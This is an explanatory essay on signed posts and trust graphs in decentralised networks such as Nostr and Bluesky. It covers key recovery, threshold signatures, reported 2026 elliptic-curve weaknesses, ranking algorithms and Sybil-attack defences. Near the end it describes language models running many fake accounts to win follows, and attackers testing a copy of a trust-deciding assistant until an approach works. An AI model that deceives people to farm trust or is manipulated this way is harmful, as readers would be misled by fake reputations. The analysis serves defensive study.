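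A third approach is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979. It splits the key into shares, for example three, any two of which can rebuild it. The key in the signing example was x = 7, with arithmetic modulo 11. Ines's software picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at zero, say 7 + 3z, and gives three friends its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. One share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Two shares determine the line, so the first two friends can calculate 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

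In this form, called social recovery, the friends restore Ines's key if she loses it, but two of them could also conspire to take it. staab therefore recommends splitting only the migration key, which becomes useless after one use. A reviewer suggested encrypting that key with a password first so that the friends couldn't use it on their own, but then Ines couldn't recover it if she forgot the password.

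Threshold signing uses the shares without reassembling the key. It works with Schnorr signatures because s = k + e·x is a sum, and two people can each compute part of it. In the earlier example, k was 3, e was 5 and s came to 5. Suppose the two friends pick random numbers 1 and 2, which add up to the same k. The first sends 1 + 5·2·10 = 101, which leaves 2 when divided by 11, and the second sends 2 − 5·2 = −8, which leaves 3. These add up to 5, the same signature as before, and neither friend has learned that x = 7. FROST, a threshold scheme published in 2024 by the Internet Research Task Force, a body for long-term internet research, adds protection against a participant who chooses random numbers dishonestly. Ines could keep one share on her phone, one on her laptop and one with a service, and a thief would need two of them.

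These precautions only help authors who take them. Bitcoin users manage the same kind of keys with money at stake, and Katharina Krombholz and colleagues surveyed 990 of them for a 2016 paper. More than a fifth had lost bitcoins or keys at least once, most often through their own mistakes, such as formatting a disk. Nearly half kept at least some of their coins with a web service. The respondents were volunteers from an early technical community, and a blogger with no money at risk would probably take less care. PGP has also fared poorly with ordinary users. If signed posts became common, most authors would probably leave their keys with a host.

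### The December 2026 announcements

Keeping a private key secret protects an author only if nobody can compute it from the public key. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always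 existed'* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

The signature schemes used for posts today may be among those affected. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to look for EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Those curves include secp256k1, which Nostr uses and the AT Protocol accepts. But Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the guidance does not call the listed algorithms broken or weakened. The NSA does not currently approve any of them for national security systems anyway.

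In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks so largely because the NSA left RSA, an older scheme, off the list. Garrett sees a possible innocent explanation, that the NSA simply wants people to use nothing weaker than they must. But he thinks browser makers' decisions support Valsorda's reading. Google's Chrome will soon stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, but it still accepts comparable ones that use RSA-2048.

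The New York Times then reported a "serious mathematical attack" on elliptic-curve cryptography that needs no quantum computer, as summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. One of the newspaper's sources said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the cryptography, but the newspaper could not establish how severe it is or which curves it affects. Nobody has publicly shown a forged signature on Nostr or Bluesky. A British official told reporters that criminals using AI could not currently carry out the attack, so spammers cannot use it yet.

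Projects that rely on these signatures reacted differently. In AT Protocol's *Post-Quantum Atproto*, Bluesky's protocol team reported no known attack. It plans to add ML-DSA signatures and later retire the elliptic-curve ones, which it expects to take months. It is reluctant to choose new algorithms before the protocol's working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, gives its view. The developer of polyproto, another decentralised identity protocol, decided against any immediate replacement and wants proof first (bitfl0wer, 2026, *A Statement on Replacing Ed25519, and on Quantum-Secure polyproto*). Bitcoin also relies on secp256k1, and some of its developers began drafting an upgrade. In *Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade* (2026), they write that confidence in the curve "seems to be eroding". All of these projects would have had to move eventually,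 because NIST had already decided to deprecate elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

### What a broken scheme would mean for old posts

If someone could feasibly compute private keys from public ones, they could sign anything as any author, with any date. Ines's old signatures would still pass the check, but so would forgeries, so a reader who found a post dated 2024 in an archive couldn't tell whether it was genuine.

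An independent timestamp from before the break would still help, because it can show that a signature existed when nobody could forge one. OpenTimestamps relies on hashes, which AT Protocol lists as unaffected. But the timestamp has to cover the signature itself, and a Nostr post's identifier doesn't include the signature. A forger could write a post in Ines's name today, timestamp its identifier, and add the forged signature once the scheme is broken.

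Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, argued that signatures need replacing less urgently than encryption, as reported in EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026). That makes sense for logins, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later but can't forge a login that has already happened. It is less reassuring for an archive of posts, where a forger can add backdated posts at any time.

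Moving to a new signature scheme is fairly easy when the identity is separate from the key. Once the AT Protocol supports ML-DSA, a did:plc operation can install new keys under the old name, and one new commit will cover every post still in the repository. Host custody is an advantage here, because hosts that hold their users' rotation keys can do this for millions of accounts, including abandoned ones, without asking anyone.

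The timing matters because the log shows the public half of every rotation key. An attacker who could compute private keys from these would also have Ines's paper key, so the ranking would give no protection. The old keys would be useless once the new ones were in place and the 72 hours had passed, provided the directory kept the log honestly. New keys add no protection while apps and the directory still accept the old kind. Valsorda likewise says that authentication in general is secure only after the last vulnerable key is gone.

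KERI's published hash also helps here, because an attacker can't compute a private key from a public key that is still hidden. If Ines had chosen an ML-DSA key as her next key, she could rotate to it even after her current signature scheme had failed.

Nostr has the hardest migration, because an account's identity is a secp256k1 public key. A new scheme needs a new key and therefore a new identity, while every follow, reply and vouch still refers to the old one. An author can use the old key to sign a pointer to the new one, but readers can trust the pointer only if the author signs and timestamps it before forgery becomes possible. Naming a successor in advance doesn't help if the successor is another public key on the same curve. Authors who have died or lost interest won't sign anything, so their accounts would stay permanently open to forgery. If each forgery remained expensive, attackers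 would start with the keys that have the best reputations.

### What a lasting key gives away

An author builds a reputation only by continuing to use the same identity, which also lets anyone collect everything that identity has signed. A reader who learns that a Nostr key belongs to Ines can find her bicycle guides, her arguments about local politics and whatever she wrote at nineteen. Copies may be on relays she has never heard of, and her signature on each one lets readers confirm that it is genuine.

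Mail servers sign outgoing messages to help receivers catch forged senders, though few users know it. When WikiLeaks published the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, in 2016, readers could use those signatures to check that many of the emails were unaltered. The cryptographer Matthew Green later urged Google to publish its old private signing keys at regular intervals. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so a signature would no longer prove that a leaked email was real. Some chat apps achieve a similar effect by authenticating messages in a way that the recipient could have faked. Neither method suits signed posts, because strangers must be able to check them, often years later.

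Ines can use separate keys for separate parts of her life, one for bicycles and another for writing about her illness. Her posting times, writing style and shared internet address may still connect them. The second key also starts with no reputation, so Tom's app treats it like the thousand keys somebody made that morning. Ravi could vouch for it, but he would have to know it was hers, and if he vouches for few people, his public vouch narrows down whose it could be.

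## How does a trust graph turn links between keys into a ranking?

Each follow or vouch links one key to another, and Tom's app has to use those links to rank the posts it shows him.

The simplest rule shows only accounts within two follows of the reader. Tom follows Ravi and Ravi follows Ines, so Tom sees her posts, but he doesn't see a spammer whom nobody in his circle follows. The app needs only the follow lists of the people Tom follows, so it can apply the rule on a phone. But if Ravi follows 5,000 accounts out of politeness, all 5,000 get the same standing as Ines. A good writer three follows away stays hidden, and raising the limit to three lets in more junk. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) shows the problem on an invented web of seven pages. Every page within two links of the hand-checked good pages was good, but the one page added by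 a third link was spam that a good page had linked to.

Coracle, a Nostr app, uses a count instead. According to Hillebrand's *Trust Without Ceremonies*, an account's score is the number of people the reader follows who also follow that account, minus a penalty for those who have muted it. The app can sort by this score, but every follow counts the same, whether the follower follows ten accounts or ten thousand.

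### A walk that keeps returning to the reader

Personalised PageRank scores reflect both how far an account is from the reader and how selective its followers are. The method adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A simulated walker starts at the reader's account. At each step, it has a 15% chance of jumping back to the reader. Otherwise, it moves to a randomly chosen account that the current account follows. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there over a very long walk.

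Suppose a reader, R, follows A and B. A follows B and C, B follows only A, and C follows only A. The scores must satisfy four equations:

- R = 0.15
- A = 0.85 · (R/2 + B + C)
- B = 0.85 · (R/2 + A/2)
- C = 0.85 · A/2

R follows two accounts, so each receives half of what R passes on. B and C follow only A, so A receives everything they pass on. An app can solve the equations by starting with the whole score on R and applying them repeatedly until the numbers stop changing, which takes two rounds here.

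| | R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.244 | 0.181 |
| After three rounds | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.244 | 0.181 |

R's own score comes only from the 15% of steps that jump back, and an app can ignore it. A scores well above B, although R follows both, because B and C each follow only A. Coracle's count gives all three a score of 1, because exactly one of the people R follows also follows A, and the same is true of B and of C.

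If a thousand spam accounts all follow one another and also follow R, the walker never reaches them, because it moves only from a follower to the account it follows and nobody in the group follows a spam account. Each spam account scores zero, and would still score zero if there were a million of them. In ordinary PageRank, the walker jumps to a random account in the whole network instead of back to R. The thousand spam accounts would then hold about 99% of the total score, and each would score about half as much as C. In the personalised version, spammers can try to raise their scores above zero by getting someone in the group to follow one of their accounts.

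The score of an account p is r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/f(q) + (1 − α) · d(p). The sum runs over the accounts q that follow p, f(q) is the number of accounts that q follows, and α is 0.85 in the example. d(p) is the probability that the walker lands on p after a jump. For a personalised ranking, d is 1 for the reader and 0 for everyone else.

A higher chance of jumping back keeps trust closer to the reader. If it were 30% in the example, C's score would fall from 0.181 to about 0.12. The score also rises with the number of separate routes from the reader to an account, and pippellia, a co-founder of the scoring service Vertex, describes it as a mixture of distance and number of routes. Other measures capture only one of these. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis (2026), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, point out that the shortest path ignores how many routes there are, while network flow doesn't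 penalise long ones.

Following one walker for long enough gives a good estimate of the scores without solving any equations. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis describe how Pinterest does this to recommend images. About 100,000 steps produce a thousand recommendations in 50 milliseconds, on one machine that holds the whole graph of 17 billion links in memory. Vertex's *Crawler v2* does something similar for Nostr. It collects follow lists around the clock, stores random walks through them and updates the walks as people change whom they follow.

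### Trust that starts from chosen seeds

Gyöngyi and colleagues designed TrustRank, which uses almost the same formula, to help search engine staff find spam without checking every page by hand. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. An expert inspects a small set of candidate pages, and the good ones become seeds. The program sets d to an equal share for each seed and to zero for all other pages, then applies the formula for a fixed number of rounds. Trust shrinks with each link away from the seeds. It also splits among the links on a page, because people who link to hundreds of pages probably check each one less carefully. If a page receives links from two fully trusted pages, one with two links and the other with three, it gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, before any reduction for distance.

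There should be few seeds, because the expert has to check every one, but every good page should be a short path from at least one of them. Gyöngyi and colleagues used fewer than 200 sites. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis suggest starting from the pages with the highest ordinary PageRank, or from domains with controlled membership such as .edu and .gov. They also describe a measure that combines the two rankings, called spam mass, which is the fraction of a page's ordinary PageRank that disappears when trust can start only from the seeds. With R as the only seed, each of the thousand spam accounts would have a spam mass of 1.

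EigenTrust applies the idea to file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another's computers and some of the files are fakes. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give each computer one trust value based on the files it has supplied. Each user first rates the others by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. Someone who had eight good files and two bad ones from J, and three good and one bad from K, rates them 6 and 2. Dividing by the total gives 0.75 and 0.25, so that nobody gains influence by handing out larger numbers. These fractions fill a table, C, and the trust values t satisfy

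t = (1 − a) · Cᵀt + a · p

Cᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, so that trust passes from the rater to the rated. The list p gives each seed's starting trust, and a is the seeds' weight in the formula. EigenTrust would give exactly the scores in the table above if R were the only seed, a were 0.15 and everyone split their ratings equally among the accounts they follow.

### Trust as a limited flow

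Advogato, a community website where free-software developers certified one another, used a different calculation. Raph Levien, who built the site, describes it in his draft thesis, *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004). The method treats trust like water that flows from the seeds along the certificates. Each account has a capacity, the most trust it can receive, and capacities fall with distance from the seeds. An account that receives any flow keeps one unit, which admits it to the community, and can pass on the rest.

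Suppose R is the seed with a capacity of 4, A and B have 2 each, and C has 1. R keeps one unit, sends two to A and sends one to B. A keeps one and passes one to C, so all four get in. If somebody then tricks A into certifying a thousand fake accounts, A still has only one unit to pass on, so it can admit at most one of them, and only in place of C. Levien calls this a group metric because it evaluates accounts together instead of one at a time. It limits how many bad accounts a careless member can let in, however many certificates that member signs. But it only admits or rejects each account, so an app would still need another way to decide which admitted authors to show first.

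Iftode's draft ranks keys by their recorded dealings and can use flow in a similar way. A dealing counts in full only if both parties signed a record of it, whereas a follow needs one signature. A key's score is the product of three numbers: how much flow reaches it from the seeds, how intact its chain of records is, and how many different partners it has dealt with. A key that no flow reaches therefore scores zero, even if its records are intact.

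### Counting mutes and reports

None of these methods handles disapproval well. If R stops following B in the worked example, B's score falls only from 0.244 to 0.195, because A still vouches for B. PageRank gives R no way to mark B as a nuisance. EigenTrust lets bad downloads cancel good ones from the same supplier, but it replaces any negative total with zero, so a supplier who sent a user ten fake files gets the same rating from that user as a stranger.

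GrapeRank, a method for Nostr, uses follows, mutes and reports. *The Pretty Good way to calculate a user's influence within your web* (prettyGood, 2024) defines an account's influence as its average rating multiplied by the certainty of that average. In the version david describes, a follow counts as a rating of 1 and a mute as 0, and each rating has a weight equal to the rater's influence. The sum of the weights, called the input, determines the certainty, which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. One curve with this shape is certainty = 1 − e^(−α · input), where α sets how fast it rises.

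Suppose Ines has two followers, with influence 0.9 and 0.6, and α is 1. Her average is 1, her input is 1.5 and her certainty is 0.78, so her influence is 0.78. Then somebody with influence 0.5 mutes her. Her input rises to 2 and her certainty to 0.86, but her average falls to 0.75, so her influence drops to 0.65. A mute from a spam account would have no effect, because the account's influence is zero. The mute also slightly affects the accounts Ines follows or mutes, because her follows and mutes now have less weight.

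Certainty levels off as the input grows, so having many followers helps less than in PageRank. Raising the input from 3 to 30 moves the certainty only from 0.95 to nearly 1. prettyGood wanted this in order to stop a few famous accounts from taking most of the attention, as they do on commercial platforms.

GrapeRank is harder to analyse than PageRank. straycat (2024), who proposed the name, notes that PageRank is linear, so matrix algebra can solve it exactly, while GrapeRank is not and needs repeated approximation. pippellia asks whether the repetition always settles on an answer, and whether small changes in the graph could cause large changes in the scores. pippellia also examined a chart in which accounts two and three follows from the reader covered the whole range of scores, which suggests that distance hardly matters. Readers can shorten the distance to an account by following someone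 closer to it, so if distance has little effect, they lose a way to adjust their own ranking. pippellia runs a competing service, but these are reasonable questions to ask before relying on a score. A reader looking for unfamiliar experts, though, may be glad if distance counts for little.

| Method | Trust starts from | Result | Effect of a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-follow rule | The reader | A separate list for each reader | None |
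| Coracle's count | The reader | A separate score for each reader | Subtracts, if the reader follows whoever muted |
| Personalised PageRank | The reader | A separate score for each reader | None |
| TrustRank | Pages an expert has checked | One score for everyone | None |
| EigenTrust | Trusted members | One score for everyone | Cancels good ratings from the same person |
| Advogato | Trusted members | One yes or no for everyone | None |
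| GrapeRank | The reader | A separate score for each reader | Lowers the average |

TrustRank, EigenTrust and Advogato's metric need the links of the whole network, and somebody has to choose seeds on behalf of everyone. The other methods need only the part of the graph that the reader can reach. That part is small for the two-follow rule and Coracle's count, but it may be nearly the whole graph for personalised PageRank on a well-connected network.

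### Follows, vouches and subjects

A ranking also depends on which links it counts. Hillebrand argues that trust should be a by-product of what people do anyway. Signing PGP keys was a separate task, whereas every Nostr user already publishes a signed follow list. pippellia made the related point on the podcast Trust Revolution that people keep their follow lists current because the lists determine what they see. If a thief takes over a friend's key and posts rubbish, people unfollow the key so that they don't have to see it. They have no similar reason to withdraw an old PGP signature.

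But a follow is as loose an endorsement as a link between blogs, and pippellia concedes that people follow others for many reasons. Few people write explicit vouches, but payments could be a compromise. Nostr users can send one another small amounts of Bitcoin, called zaps, and pippellia suggests that running PageRank on zaps would measure something closer to value than to popularity. It would also favour authors whose readers have money to spend, and most readers never pay for a post.

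A single score per key also doesn't show which subjects the key's owner can be trusted on. Tom might trust Ines on bottom brackets but not on vaccines. straycat's *Separation of Trust and Client* distinguishes a general score, which shows that an account belongs to a real person worth some attention, from narrower ones, such as whether to believe that the person is a doctor or knows good restaurants. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis describe a version of PageRank in which the walker jumps back only to pages on a chosen subject. It can use a separate ranking for each of 16 broad categories, including arts, business and sports. *Topical TrustRank*, from 2006, also divides trust by subject.

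Scoring each subject separately leaves fewer ratings per subject. A key with fifty followers may have only two who know anything about its views on bicycles. straycat therefore wants services to report confidence separately from the score, so that a reader can tell one friend's five-star rating from a hundred independent ones. A general score is probably enough to keep out spam, since most spam accounts have no standing on any subject, but it can be badly wrong for choosing between two honest authors.

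### Who computes the score

A phone can work out Coracle's count, but it can't hold the follow lists of a whole network. Apps also can't calculate some useful totals by themselves, such as all the zaps an account has received (Pamplona, 2024). Separate services therefore do these calculations. Relatr, for example, combines distance in the graph with checks on an account's profile, and each copy calculates scores from the viewpoint of one chosen key (OpenSats' *Web of Trust*).

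Nostr's *NIP-85 Trusted Assertions*, an optional specification, defines a common format for publishing such scores. Tom signs a list of the services he trusts and the relay that holds each one's scores, and he can encrypt the list. A service publishes a signed event that gives Ines's key a rank from 0 to 100, say 89. It can add other facts, including her follower count, the date of her first post and the number of reports about her. Tom's app fetches the event from the relay and checks the service's signature. Services can use other kinds of event to score a single post, an article that its author can revise, or something outside Nostr, such as a book or website. They should publish who controls each of their keys and how the scoring works. The specification's example describes an algorithm that counts follows and mutes, ignores reports and gives extra points to anyone around Boston.

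With this arrangement, Tom can use the same scores in every app. This avoids the problem in straycat's example, where an account scores 89 in one app and 74 in another with no explanation. The app can also save published scores and keep using them when the service is offline.

According to Hillebrand, Vertex rejected NIP-85 because it regards published scores as generic, when a key's trustworthiness depends on who is asking. Vertex also objected that a reader must already know a key to look up its score, so the format can't suggest whom to follow.

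The current NIP-85 specification allows personalised scores, so the objection that its scores are generic doesn't hold. A service that personalises its scores must use a separate key for each user, so Tom and Ravi can receive different scores for Ines from the same service. The main difficulty is the number of scores. A service with 10,000 readers, each wanting scores for 50,000 accounts, would have to sign 500 million events and replace them as the graph changed, whereas Vertex can wait until somebody requests a score.

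The objection about discovery is stronger. DVMCP's *Trusted Assertions in Relatr* explains that search has to work on request, because nobody can publish the answers to every possible query in advance. Relatr therefore publishes scores for known accounts and answers live requests for everything else. That seems sensible, though each live request reveals something to the service about what Tom is reading.

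Either way, Tom has to trust the service's calculations. OpenSats writes that Vertex signs its responses so that an app can verify them without trusting the host. The signature shows that a score came from Vertex, but not that Vertex calculated it fairly. Since follow lists are public, a competitor could expose a serious fraud by recomputing a sample of scores. Small differences wouldn't prove fraud, because two honest services may have collected slightly different lists.

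A service also needs its own policy towards strangers. In the interview, pippellia explained that Vertex answers up to 100 free requests a day from keys it considers reputable. Vertex promises each reader a personal ranking, but it can't use Tom's viewpoint to decide which keys are reputable, so it uses ordinary PageRank over the whole network. A new key must also keep a good enough standing for a week before Vertex adds it to its database.

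DVMCP takes seriously the complaint that scoring people resembles social credit, and replies that anyone can run Relatr, change the formula or choose another provider. Users of a platform with a single secret score don't have these options. But most people don't change default settings, so whoever chooses an app's default provider will have considerable influence over what its users see.

### From a key's score to a post's rank

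Tom wants to read posts, but the methods so far mostly score keys. *Introducing Vertex* (pippellia, 2025) offers developers personalised recommendations and protection against impersonation. For feeds and replies, an app can use the same scores to drop posts from keys below some threshold, then sort the rest by the author's score and other factors, such as how recent the post is.

Suppose the app halves a post's value every twelve hours. A, with a score of 0.425, posted a day ago, and C, with a score of 0.181, posted an hour ago. A's post is now worth 0.425 · 0.25 = 0.11 and C's is worth 0.17, so C's ranks first. If both had posted at the same moment, A's would rank first, even if it was a few careless lines and C's was a guide that took a week to write.

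To do better, the app needs evidence about the post itself, and it can get this by adding up the scores of the people who liked it. If A and B both like C's guide, the guide gains 0.425 + 0.244 and ranks above A's careless post, while a thousand likes from the spam accounts add nothing. A service can publish this kind of total using NIP-85's scores for single posts. Levien (2002), in *Alternate trust metric algorithm*, had already worked out how to pass confidence in individual assertions along trust links, and these could include "this post is worth reading".

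A post gets likes only after somebody has read it, though, so the author's score determines where its first readers see it. Their likes then rank it for everyone else. A new author with a score of zero may never get any readers.

A bad post by a good author starts near the top, and some people will like it out of habit. Tom can unfollow or mute the author, but then he loses the good posts too. Most people wouldn't do either over one lazy article, so the author's next post would start just as high.

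## Can spammers beat a trust graph with fake accounts or bought trust?

Spam accounts followed only by one another score zero in a ranking that starts from Tom. To score higher, they need a few real people to follow them.

Running many fake accounts to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether members of an open network can tell that two unfamiliar accounts belong to different parties when no authority checks identities. One way is to make each newcomer do some computation. The checker sends a random number, and the newcomer must find text to put around it so that the hash of the whole ends in a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking the answer takes a single hash.

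Douceur proved four limits on such tests. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as a hundred members. If newcomers don't all take the test at the same moment, the attacker can retake it under any number of new names. Vouching doesn't help much, because if members accept anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker with three accounts can vouch for any number of others. If members also run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one cheap computer can divide 9,000 members into groups of three and pass the test under a different name for each group. Each group then vouches for its name, which gives the attacker 3,000 accounts.

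He concluded that a large network can't prevent Sybil attacks without some central authority, and that many systems that seem to manage without one rely on one indirectly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses. A did:web identity relies on the domain name system in the same way.

Fake accounts do the most harm in systems that count each account equally, as a vote does. Tom's app doesn't need to determine how many people control a thousand keys if it can keep the keys' combined influence small.

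### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation measure can resist Sybil attacks. A measure is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores the same (Traupman). Follower counts and ordinary PageRank are both symmetric.

The idea behind the proof is to copy the whole network. Suppose Ines ranks above Viktor in a network of 10,000 accounts. Viktor makes 10,000 fake accounts, one for each real one, and has them follow one another in exactly the same pattern. A measure that looks only at the pattern of links can't distinguish the two identical halves, so it must give the copy of Ines the same score as Ines. Viktor controls that copy, and he didn't need to persuade any real person to follow him.

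A ranking that starts from Tom's key isn't symmetric, because Tom is in only one of the halves. Cheng and Friedman showed that some measures of this kind, based on paths or flows, resist Sybil attacks. The simplest example is distance from Tom. Every path from Tom to Viktor's fakes passes through an account of Viktor's that some real person follows. Adding fakes behind that account can't bring it closer to Tom, and no fake behind it can be closer to Tom than the account itself.

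Personalised PageRank falls short of this standard, though it limits the damage.

### What one mistaken follow costs

In the earlier example, R follows A and B, A follows B and C, and B and C each follow A. Now suppose a spammer runs two accounts, X and Y, that follow each other, and tricks C into following X as well. The link from C to X is an attack edge, meaning a link from an honest account to a fake one. The equations for A, X and Y become:

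- A = 0.85 · (R/2 + B + C/2)
- X = 0.85 · (C/2 + Y)
- Y = 0.85 · X

The table gives the scores, along with those for two variations.

| | No attack | C follows X | A follows X instead | C follows X, 30% chance of jumping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| A | 0.425 | 0.257 | 0.228 | 0.282 |
| B | 0.244 | 0.173 | 0.128 | 0.204 |
| C | 0.181 | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.099 |
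| X | 0 | 0.168 | 0.232 | 0.068 |
| Y | 0 | 0.142 | 0.197 | 0.047 |

After C's mistake, the two spam accounts, X and Y, hold 0.31 of all the trust, and X outranks C. C passes just 0.0465 to X at each step. But X and Y follow only each other, so a walker that reaches X stays on those two accounts until it jumps back to R, which takes 6.7 steps on average. Their share of the trust is therefore 0.0465 · 6.7 = 0.31.

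Y raises X's score by sending the walker back to X. If X had no partner and followed only R, it would score 0.063, so one fake helper nearly triples its score. If X followed a thousand fakes that all followed it back, it would still score 0.168 and the whole group would still hold 0.31. But a second attack edge, with B also following X, would raise the spammer's share to 0.52. The harm therefore depends on how many honest accounts follow a fake one, and hardly at all on how many fakes there are.

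The result also depends on which account the spammer tricks. If it is A instead of C, X gets the highest score of any account R might read. A higher chance of jumping back helps. At 30%, X scores below C.

These accounts follow only two or three others, so each follow is valuable. If C followed a thousand accounts, X would get about a five-hundredth as much from C.

A feed that ranks posts by the total score of the people who liked them has the same weakness. When C follows X, likes from X and Y on their own advertisement add 0.31 to its total, more than a like from A would add.

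### Limiting the fakes that each attack edge lets in

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) tried to turn this observation into a guarantee with *SybilGuard*, which starts from a graph of real friendships, strong enough that the two friends have exchanged a secret key, perhaps by phone. Each account fixes a random pairing of its links, so a route arriving by one link always leaves by the same other link. A member's software traces routes from the member and from a stranger, and accepts the stranger if the routes cross.

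In a network of a million people, routes need to be about 2,000 steps long. Two honest routes of that length will almost certainly cross, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A fake account's route can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack edge. Because the pairings are fixed, all routes that cross the same attack edge in the same direction follow the same path from there, differing only in how many steps they have left. Each position on that path can hold only one key, so one attack edge admits at most about 2,000 fakes, even if the attacker has made a billion.

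*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, uses many short routes instead of a long one and compares only the last link of each. This cuts the number of fake accounts an attacker can get accepted to about 10 for each friendship with an honest member. To outnumber a million honest members, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 such friendships, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can do much better.

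*SocialFilter* (Sirivianos, Yang and Kim, 2009) applied the method to email spam. Mail servers share reports about computers that send spam, and each server gives more weight to reports from administrators who pass a SybilLimit-like check. In a simulation on 50,000 Facebook accounts, only a tenth of the servers could recognise spam themselves. The others identified 92% of spammers' connections with more than 50% confidence and flagged no innocent senders. But the simulated spammers did not use the kind of attack that real spammers soon came to prefer.

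### Why real networks don't fit

Both guarantees assume that honest people form one well-connected network and that few attack edges lead out of it. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four such schemes and found that they all work in much the same way, by ranking people in the trusted account's own tight-knit community above everyone else. Tom's cyclists may have as few links to a group of Finnish knitters as to a ring of spammers, and a scheme that uses only links can't tell those two groups apart.

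Accuracy here is the chance that a scheme ranks a random honest account above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5. Across eight real networks, accuracy was lower in those more divided into communities (correlation −0.81). On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, an attacker who placed the same number of links closer to the trusted account pushed accuracy well below 0.5, meaning the schemes usually ranked fakes above honest accounts.

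*SoK*, a 2013 survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, came to a similar view and suggested a smaller goal. A reader's software would list the most trustworthy accounts in the reader's own part of the graph, rather than judge everyone. That is close to what Tom wants, since he loses little if the app ranks the knitters with the spammers. The survey tested personalised PageRank, with each score divided by the account's number of links. On a Facebook graph, this method performed about as well as SybilLimit while facing five times as many attack edges.

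Alvisi and colleagues then simulated a cruder attack, which other researchers had seen on RenRen, a Chinese social network. Each fake account there sent friend requests to large numbers of real users, many of whom accepted, and the fakes didn't form clusters. In the simulation, the chance of ranking an honest account above a fake was 0.45 for SybilLimit, 0.44 for SybilGuard and 0.37 for their own preferred method, all worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

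On RenRen, real users had more than half of their friend requests accepted, and their friends tended to know one another. Flagging accounts that failed on both counts caught more than 98% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real users. A spammer can pass both checks by having his fakes befriend one another. But if real people accept a tenth of the fakes' requests, each fake needs seven fake friends for every real one, and the random-walk methods detect that kind of cluster. Using both kinds of defence therefore restricts the spammer more than using either alone.

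Viswanath and colleagues suggest limiting what fake accounts can gain instead of trying to identify them. Their example is SumUp, a voting system that restricts how many votes can come through any link at the edge of the trusted group. This approach leaves harmless second identities alone, such as the separate key Ines uses to write about her illness.

### Farming, buying and automating trust

On RenRen, one accepted friend request created a link in both directions. Follows on Nostr and Bluesky go one way, so a fake account gains trust only if a real user follows it back. Some people follow everyone back, out of politeness or to get a larger audience, and spammers can find them by following thousands of accounts and keeping the ones that respond. PageRank gives follows from these people little weight, but Coracle counts them like any other.

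Buying fake followers doesn't help a spammer reach Tom, as OpenSats points out. Buying a real account works better because its followers come with it. A blogger with 3,000 readers could sell her key to an advertiser, and every app would rank the advertiser's posts as if they were hers until her readers noticed.

Key rotation, which lets Ines recover from a theft, also makes it easier to sell an identity. The buyer of a Nostr key can never be sure that the seller hasn't kept a copy, which should lower the price. With a did:plc identity, the seller can sign an operation that lists only the buyer's keys. After 72 hours she can't undo it, so the buyer has sole control.

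Sybil defences assume that making friends takes time, as it does for a person, but a language model can write passable posts, reply to comments and remember what people said last week for a thousand accounts. Nobody knows how many attack edges such a campaign would collect, but each one would take far less work than it did when researchers wrote SybilGuard. If readers also let assistant programs decide whom to follow or vouch for, an attacker can run a copy of the same assistant and test approaches on it until one works.

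Tom should worry about an account whose owner plans to exploit the trust it has earned, but a model-run account that writes useful posts for years isn't necessarily a problem for him.

### Two years of good behaviour

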